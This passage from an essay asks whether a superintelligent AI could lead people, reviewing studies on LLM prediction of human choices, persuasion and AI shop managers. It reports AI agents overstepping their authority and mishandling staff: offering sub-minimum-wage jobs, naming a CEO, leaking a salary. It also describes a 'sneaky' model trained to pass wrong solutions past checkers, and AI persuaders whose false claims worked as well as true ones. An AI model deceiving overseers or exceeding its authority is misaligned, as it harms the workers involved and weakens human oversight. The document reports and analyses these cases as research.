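where lower is better. A model that gives the person's response a probability of 50% scores 0.69 for it, and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30. The best model of all, a base model with 72 billion parameters, averaged 1.557. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%, in a collection that includes tasks with a great many possible answers, such as saying the first word that comes to mind.

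Post-trained models did worse than their base models in nearly every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Post-trained models also picked the person's actual response less often, so overconfidence in the most likely response can't fully explain the drop.

These losses are small, but they have grown. In successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the loss from instruction training was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. This is a problem for the intelligence-gap argument, because it suggests that making a model more capable by training it on human text improves its model of people, and that the losses come from the instruction training that follows.

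*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much larger effect in a setting closer to leadership. It compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller. It also tested single-round games and choices between lotteries. The table gives the number of pairs in which each version predicted people better, excluding pairs in which neither predicted well enough for a useful comparison.

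| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Simple games over ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models predicted people better than base models did when the people had no history with each other. Even in the longer bargaining games, they predicted the first round better in 61 pairs and worse in 32. From the second round onwards, the base models were better in 82 of 86 pairs. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people ought to behave and how they do. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, and raters approve of fairness and cooperation. People in a first round may act roughly as they should. By the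 fifth round, someone may turn down a good offer to punish the other player for an earlier insult.

Access to participants' earlier choices may also explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Post-training made predictions worse in every area that Binz and colleagues examined, including risky choices, but it improved predictions in the lottery study. The participants in Psych-201 made many choices in a row, and the models were given the earlier ones, whereas each lottery was presented on its own.

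The longer games are more relevant to leadership because the neighbours have known each other for years. Whether the man at number 12 turns up may depend on an old grudge over a hedge trimmer. An LLM that expects everyone to be reasonable would predict the neighbours' behaviour poorly.

A formula that Shapira and colleagues cite shows how post-training could cause this. In a common method, developers reward the model for good responses and penalise it for moving too far from the base model. In theory, the best possible result gives a response x the probability

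p_post(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a base model expects 60% of people to reject an insulting offer and 40% to accept it. If raters prefer the more agreeable response, so that r/β is higher by 2 for accepting, post-training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The model now expects 83% to accept and only 17% to reject.

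Changing the instructions didn't eliminate the base models' advantage. When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do in the bargaining and negotiation games, base models still predicted better in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. They did better almost as often when the instructions described the player as selfish or emotional. Their advantage also tended to be greater among larger models.

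The evidence has two important gaps. Both studies tested only open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of their best models. The researchers also read the probabilities straight from the models, without letting them reason first. A person asked for an instant guess about a stranger might likewise assume that he will be sensible, and then think of the hedge trimmer. A reasoning model might correct itself in the same way, but the experiments didn't test this.

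Even if it wouldn't, the loss is avoidable. Post-training leaves the base model intact, so an AI system could consult it whenever it needed to predict someone. If the system's developers knew the reward, they could also reverse the formula by multiplying each probability by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which turns the 83% in the example back into 40%. Real training only approximates the formula, so the correction would be rough. A third option is further training on what people do, which made Centaur better at predicting them.

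But a developer would have to want this. Companies mostly train LLMs to be helpful and to get the right answer, and neither goal requires an LLM to predict that someone will refuse to dig because of a hedge trimmer.

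## Can communication and shared context bridge a large gap?

Communication can often bridge a large gap in ability. Some of the best human players have learned new ideas from superhuman game programs, and developers can train a language model to write solutions that weaker readers find easier to check. It is less clear how much of a plan people could understand if it relied on concepts no human has.

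### Checking that a listener has understood

An AI that predicts people well still can't lead them unless they understand enough of what it says. Simonton treated understanding as a fixed limit. But psychologists who study conversation see it as something two people achieve together, and think it depends only partly on their ability.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares communication to playing a piano duet. The pianists must play the same piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume. To coordinate like this, people who are communicating rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. Suppose a woman wants a ditch cleared, and she and her neighbour have both heard that the council won't do it. If she doesn't know that he has heard, she will explain it to him at length, and he may feel that she thinks he is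 stupid.

People have to keep updating their common ground as they talk. According to the website Garden Patch's summary of the chapter, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker says something, and the listener then gives some evidence of having understood, such as a paraphrase or a sensible reply. If the woman says they will start at the culvert and the man asks whether she means the one by the church, she learns that he was about to go to the wrong place. A ten-year-old who plays there would avoid this mistake, even though a visiting professor could make it.

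The two of them don't need to understand each other completely. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, writes that people aim to understand each other "sufficiently well for the purpose at hand". The man needs to know where to dig, how deep to go and when to stop, and none of that requires knowing hydrology. He would need to know the same things if a superintelligence had asked him to dig.

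Feedback strongly affects whether people reach that point. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) mention that researchers have extended the theory to partners with unequal expertise, and to the difference between taking part in a conversation and overhearing it. An overhearer hears the same words but can't ask which culvert she means. Simonton assumes that leaders speak at their own level whoever is listening, which effectively makes every follower an overhearer. An AI that talked to each resident separately could let them all ask questions.

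The AI would still have to check whether they had understood, because people often pretend to understand to avoid looking stupid, and in a text chat it would not see a puzzled face. It could ask the man to describe what he is going to do on Saturday, just as a careful nurse asks a patient to explain how they will take their new pills before sending them home.

### Is the problem ability or difference?

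Hollingworth blamed the gap in intelligence when a six-year-old she described and his playmates could not understand each other, but the children also differed in vocabulary and interests. People who say they can't talk to someone with a much lower or higher IQ may likewise be describing a lack of common ground.

Research on autism has raised a similar question. Milton proposed a "double empathy problem" as an alternative to the usual view that autistic people have trouble with social communication. *The social self* describes this problem as a breakdown in mutual understanding that can occur between any two people and is more likely if their dispositions are very different. For example, *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other a lot and make small signs of listening, while autistic pairs get on better when they do less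 of this. Someone in a mixed pair could easily misread the other person even if both communicate well with people like themselves.

Milton had little evidence for his idea. *Do you feel me?* describes this evidence as his own experience, anecdotes and a limited amount of qualitative data. A later experiment with 72 people seemed to confirm the idea. Participants passed a story along a chain, as in the game of telephone, and chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster than chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people.

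The same research group then repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*). Each chain of six people passed on one fictional story and one factual passage. This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a statistical model that left out the type of chain over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage.

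The participants also rated their rapport with each other on a scale of 0 to 500. People who passed information on gave ratings about 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones. Ratings in all-autistic chains were almost as low as in mixed ones, so differences between partners may not explain the gap. Listeners who knew whether the other person was autistic gave ratings about 20 points higher than those who didn't, so even one extra piece of common ground may have helped.

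The new result weakens the case that a difference in disposition garbles information, but it doesn't show that a difference in intelligence garbles it. Controlling for IQ hardly changed the results. But the researchers did not set out to pair people with very different IQs, and the participants' average IQ was high. Participants also had only to retell short passages, which is easier than agreeing on a plan.

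The experiment suggests that people can understand someone well without warming to them. An AI could have the same problem with the residents. But an LLM would share their vocabulary, so it would start with far more common ground than Hollingworth's six-year-old had with his playmates.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero can't talk and was trained without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network contains many of the concepts human players use. Apparently, learning the same game was enough to give it some concepts in common with people.

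Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, of the same length. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines it had considered and judged worse. They then looked for the simplest v, with as many zeros as possible, for which

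v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. A v that passes this test measures something that is more present in the preferred line, such as active pieces. For things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered twice. First, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could express them about as well as AlphaZero's could, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates.

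The experiment tests whether people can learn some superhuman concepts, not most of them, because the researchers selected concepts that a program could learn. That selection doesn't show that people can't learn the other 98% of the candidates, many of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions and gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts. The paper does not say which result belongs to which player.

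| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero would take two moves to get it there, first using it to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the enemy king, so White can later sacrifice the queen, though the extra bishop move looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster, who had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, called the idea clever and then solved two of four new ones.

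Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One player found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. The 2023 version also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They seem to have understood the idea well enough to think of it, but not to have trusted it over their own habits.

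The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about how much people can learn. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may just have taught the players to look for strange moves. The players were also among the best in the world, and an average club player would probably have learned much less.

However, AlphaZero explained nothing, and the players could not ask it questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond. A superintelligence that could talk could respond to players' moves and also explain what was wrong with each one, so these scores may underestimate how much strong players could learn from one.

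Go provides evidence from many more players. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and one of its moves astonished the commentators. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

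The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that players learned from the programs. Some may have copied moves without knowing why they work. Even that would be of some use for leadership, because it would mean people can benefit from a far stronger player's advice before they fully understand it.

### Making answers easier to check

Nobody trained AlphaZero to make itself clear, but developers have tried to train LLMs to do so and have measured the tradeoff. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school arithmetic problems by rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve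 legibility*, they made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They instructed the large model to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was helpful and incorrect ones when it was sneaky. They then trained a new verifier to learn from the sneaky solutions and repeated the process.

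After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, and far more of its answers were correct. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A superintelligence that wanted people to follow its reasoning might have to accept a similar loss of accuracy.

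The size of the gap also mattered. The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check anything, though they can't rule out that they chose poor training settings. If they are right, there is a threshold of the kind the intelligence-gap argument depends on. We can't infer where it would be for people, because there is no way to convert a ratio of computing power into a gap between a person and a superintelligence.

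It may be possible to avoid some of the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes leaving the strong model as it is and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that weaker readers can check. The strong model's own solutions then don't have to be easy to follow. Similarly, a superintelligence might not have to speak simply if it had a good interpreter.

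Checking a solution is different from understanding how the model found it, and people can often do the first without the second. But a check is useful only if it catches mistakes. Suppose a share p of an AI's plans are good, and people accept a share a of the good plans and a share b of the bad ones. The chance that a plan they accept is good is then

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose 80% of an AI's plans are good, and people accept 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 97% of the plans they accept are good. If the AI can make its bad plans just as convincing, so that people accept 95% of those too, the figure falls to 80%, the same as if people had not checked at all. In a small pilot study, which the researchers admit had design flaws, people got worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes as its training progressed.

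### Plans that use ideas people lack

Someone who believes the intelligence-gap argument could accept all of this but say the tests were too easy. The grandmasters had studied chess all their lives, and the people who checked the arithmetic already understood addition. A superintelligence's best plans might depend on concepts that no human has. If so, any version simple enough for us to follow would mislead us.

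The computer scientist Conitzer makes a similar argument in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He considers how humans could give sensible instructions to a superintelligence that has options we could never have imagined. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts.

In one of his stories, the humans are allowed to help the ants only by telling them things. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

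Conitzer worries about the weaker side directing the stronger one, and a superintelligence leading humans would reverse those roles. The weaker side's concepts would still limit which plans the two can share. This limit is serious because it rules out the plan that would have saved the ants. But the humans in the second story do get the infected ants to move. If our position were similar, a superintelligence could lead us in some things and would have to do others without us, or not at all.

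The comparison with ants also exaggerates the difficulty. An ant can't ask or be taught what a fungus is, but people can learn concepts that their ancestors lacked. Nobody in 1750 knew what a virus was, and today most children have some idea. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, will let human understanding keep growing, but he doubts that we could be confident that nothing important lies beyond us. He points out that physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century and still lack a good intuitive grasp of it.

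That is true, but they can calculate with it, and engineers have used it to build lasers. People can evidently work with a theory they find very strange. Time is a more practical problem. If residents needed ten years of study to understand a plan, explaining it would not help get them to dig on Saturday.

A simple version of a plan is good enough if people would make the same choice after hearing the full version. For example, "Silt is blocking the ditch" is good enough if silt is the main cause of the flooding, even if it leaves out a lot. But people can't check this themselves when they can't understand the full version.

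### Two instructions

Whether people can follow a plan depends more on whether they can check it along the way than on how difficult its reasoning is. Suppose the AI tells the residents to leave the ditch alone and dig up the far end of the playing field, because it has calculated from rainfall records that an old clay drain has collapsed there. None of the residents can follow the calculation, but the AI can break the job into steps they can check.

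It asks them to look down the manhole by the gate after a dry week, and predicts that it will still contain water. It asks them to pour dye into the manhole and watch the outlet by the stream, and predicts that no dye will appear. Then it asks two people to dig one metre-deep hole at a spot it has marked, and predicts that they will find broken pipe.

The residents can understand each of these steps, and they can stop if a prediction fails. Suppose they begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is right. If it is right, all three predictions will come true. If it is wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of coming true anyway, independently of the others. The odds that it is right after three successes are

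1 : (1/4)³ = 64 : 1,

or about 98%. By then they have good reason to dig up the rest, although they know no more mathematics than before.

Now suppose the AI gives a different instruction. Forty households must run their taps on a schedule that looks random, two families must swap parking spaces, and the man at number 12 must move his compost heap three metres to the left. If everyone does this, the flooding will stop in two years.

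Each action is easy to understand, and a child could do most of them. But the residents can't see how any of them relate to flooding. They will see no sign for two years of whether the plan is working, and leaving out one action might ruin it. The AI could say that the plan alters how water moves through the soil. That might be true, but it wouldn't help anyone tell this list from a useless one. It could also do harm if the man concluded that moving the compost heap to the right would work just as well.

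The AI can't break this instruction into steps that make sense on their own. The residents could still carry it out, but only if they trusted the AI enough to act without a reason they could judge.

### Following without understanding

People often follow guidance without fully understanding the reasons behind it. A patient takes a pill without knowing how it works, and we would not usually say that the doctor has tricked or forced the patient. The patient wants to get well, knows roughly what will happen and has grounds for trusting the doctor. Similar conditions could be enough for people to willingly follow a vastly more intelligent AI.

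Some of those grounds would be available to an AI. One is a record of success. If an AI's plans each fail with probability f, the chance that n of them in a row succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f ≈ 3/n.

After 300 successes and no failures, people could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the AI's plans fail. An AI could build this record on drains and bus timetables before it asked anyone to move a compost heap. But the calculation assumes that the next plan is like the earlier ones, so people can learn little from it about a new kind of plan, and nothing about an AI that behaves well only until it has something to gain from behaving badly.

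Patients also rely on other doctors. Most people never ask for a second opinion, but they know that somebody could judge their doctor's work and that a bad doctor can lose the right to practise. No human could give a second opinion on a superintelligence's most obscure plans, but another AI might. The small verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained are an early example of a weaker system that catches a stronger one's mistakes. People would have to believe that the second AI was not making the same mistakes as the first or working with it, which would be hard if one company had trained both on the same data.

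This kind of trust would not require people to close the gap in understanding, though they may be less willing to give it to a machine than to a doctor. It would also leave them less able to handle surprises on their own. Residents who know they are looking for a collapsed drain can dig around a tree root, but if they are only following a list, they can't tell which changes matter and have to stop and ask. An AI could probably answer questions from forty households all day, though a human leader could not.

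## Do people follow AI persuaders and managers?

Current AI systems are better than human experts at changing strangers' minds in a text chat, but most of the change fades within months. People will also work for an AI manager, although in the best-documented trials they seem to have influenced the AI about as much as it influenced them.

None of these systems is vastly more intelligent than people in general, so the evidence can show whether people accept direction from a machine, but not how a huge gap in intelligence would affect their willingness to do so.

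### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

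*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled people, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparing these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

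The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best experts could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They also had a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

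| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The figures come from slightly different statistical models, so the two columns don't add up to the same total in every row.)

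Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things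 up.

So these experiments give no reason to think that LLMs understand people better than debaters do. LLMs can just present far more argument in 15 minutes.

The result still gives some reason to doubt Simonton's assumption that people stop following someone who talks over their heads. The AI's replies were instant, 300 words long and packed with facts, yet when the researchers shortened them, people rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). Knowing about an issue isn't the same as being intelligent, and any voter could discuss these policies, but the people with the most to take in were still persuaded.

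In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from the same firm, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

### How much of it lasts?

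In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. The conversations about opinions had typically taken place ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

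Suppose an AI talks to the man at number 12 in March, and his agreement that residents should clear the ditch rises from 40 to 53. If he is typical, it will be back to about 42 by the following January. Talking to him again would help, but perhaps not much. If each conversation adds d points and a share r of the effect survives until the next one, the total just after a conversation approaches

d / (1 − r).

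With d = 12.9 and r = 1.9/12.9, or about 0.15, that is roughly 15 points. A leader would talk to him far more often than once every ten months, so r would be higher. But the fifth conversation about silt would probably move him less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

To lead him, the AI would have to keep the number up and also get him to come on a particular Saturday, work alongside people he may not like, and return the next week with sore hands. In the experiments, people sat alone at a keyboard and moved a slider or gave away part of a bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The AI's best technique for changing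 opinions may therefore be a poor way to get volunteers to work on a ditch.

Time would also expose the AI's mistakes. A persuader who meets someone once loses nothing by making a false claim, since people don't notice and the conversation soon ends. But if the AI promises that clearing the ditch will keep the cellars dry and they flood in October anyway, the residents will remember that the AI made that promise.

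The humans in these experiments were also at a disadvantage because they were strangers to the people they were persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. No experiment has yet compared an AI with a persuader of this kind, such as a listener's brother.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Evidence about longer relationships comes from trials in which an AI runs a small business. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. The AI, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it would not hire Claudius for the job. Employees had talked the AI into selling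 at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius also got an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. The two agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

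The staff could still easily lead Claudius astray. During a vote on what to call the new boss, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the trial had to take the job back from him. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone.

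These are mostly failures to predict people. Claudius assumed its customers were telling the truth, but they were colleagues tricking it for fun. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This fits the evidence that post-trained LLMs expect people to behave as they should. Some of the later improvement came from customers getting tired of tricking it.

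### An AI manager with human staff

An employee, unlike a customer, is supposed to follow a manager's instructions. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna, which also ran on Claude models. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the products, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input.

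Luna was a lenient boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays a New York Times report on the shop's first four months, in which employees were late 27 times and Luna's only response was some version of "no worries". Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the newspaper that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. She also said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation", because Luna forgets things.

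Andon Labs ran a café in Stockholm in a similar way, under an agent called Mona. According to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off. One employee wanted a day off at short notice for a friend's graduation, but decided not to go because nobody could cover the shift. Luna insisted that the employee go, and the shop stayed closed for the day. Luna also agreed to let a worker who was saving for a car work every day for a month, but the researchers stepped in because this would have broken local labour law.

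In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee, as Perrigo (2026) first reported in *Time*'s *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, but had then lost track of it. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes logs in which the employee promised to arrive at 10:45 and Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet then. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

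Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then proposed a verbal warning. It recommended parting ways only after the researchers told it that formal conversations had already taken place, and humans carried out the dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Andon Labs called this the first case it knew of where an AI boss had fired someone, but admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act.

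Luna's staff did what their manager wanted in the ordinary sense: they opened the shop, stocked the shelves and watched for shoplifters. But Fortune (2026) notes that they are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. People will do a lot for a wage, whoever manages them, so the pay may explain why they did the work. The best sign of anything more is that one employee was ready to miss a graduation to keep the shop open, though Luna overruled this.

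It is hard to tell whether Luna's leniency caused the lateness. The shop had only a handful of workers, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Employees are sometimes late under human managers too. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, thought a human would have fired this employee much sooner.

Several of Luna's mistakes had little to do with understanding people. SFist (2026) reports that it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day, and it also lost the handbook. Other mistakes were failures of downward modelling. Luna treated each of one employee's late arrivals as a separate event with its own excuse, though anyone who looked at the record could have estimated about a three in four chance that the employee would be late for the next shift. It also posted an employee's salary in a public chat channel and regularly messaged staff late at night.

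The salary was an especially bad thing to reveal. SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right—and Where It Falls Dangerously Short* reports that Luna set its female employees' pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. With so few hires, the gap might have had a cause other than sex. But employees are likely to resent a manager who pays them differently for similar work and lets them find out.

An ordinary shop manager would have avoided most of Luna's errors, so they don't seem to come from a mind too far above its staff to make itself understood. NDTV reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months.

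### Taking orders from a machine

For *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues ran an experiment in which either a person or a small humanoid robot supervised people doing the tedious job of renaming computer files. When participants wanted to stop, the supervisor urged them to go on. Nearly half of those with the robot continued to the end, compared with a large majority of those with the person. Some of those who continued with the robot may have been obeying the university that had put it there. And people who carry on after asking to stop are giving in to pressure, which is different from being led.

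A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba provides better evidence about willingness. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who collect goods from lists. Some got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm and others got them from a person, but the machine and the person followed the same rule. The workers with the machine considered the process fairer and picked about 16 to 18% more. The gain lasted beyond the first day, so novelty doesn't seem to explain all of it.

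This is probably because a person who hands out work can have favourites. A warehouse picker who keeps getting lists from the far end of the building may suspect that his supervisor dislikes him, but few people think a machine holds a grudge against them. An AI that organised the digging might benefit in the same way. If it gave the man at number 12 the muddiest stretch, he could not blame the old quarrel over the hedge trimmer.

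People are more suspicious when a machine judges them. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Lee (2018) asked people to imagine management decisions made by a human or an algorithm. Participants rated the two about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. For hiring and evaluating performance, they rated the algorithm less fair and trusted it less, partly because they doubted that it could recognise a good employee. In *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that AI-generated feedback improved employees' performance, but by less when employees were told it came from an AI.

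This distinction is a problem for an AI leader, because leading requires both kinds of decision. A leader has to say who digs where, and may also have to tell someone that he is digging badly. Oliver Kayas, a workplace surveillance researcher quoted in SUCCESS, describes algorithms that propose disciplining an underperforming employee without any information about the employee's recent bereavement. A human manager can miss this too, but would be more likely to hear about it informally.

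The largest body of experience comes from platforms where software assigns and rates work. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers. Drivers generally accepted the passengers the software sent them, because refusing too many could get them removed from the platform. But some avoided kinds of trips they didn't want by switching off the app or parking where such requests were rare. Many also ignored the higher fares meant to draw them to busy areas, because the fares might drop before they arrived.

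These platforms direct a huge number of people without a human supervisor for each one, so software can clearly manage people on a large scale. But the platforms do it with money and the threat of exclusion, and the drivers' workarounds suggest that few drivers had adopted the company's goals as their own.

In a 2025 survey cited by SUCCESS, 42% of workers said they would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26% a year earlier. But it is easier to be comfortable with a hypothetical manager than a real one, and many of those workers may have had a bad human manager in mind. Employees may also follow an AI's advice without knowing it, because human managers often consult AI. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), only about 32% of managers who use AI to manage people had received formal training in doing so ethically.

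### When do people take a machine's advice?

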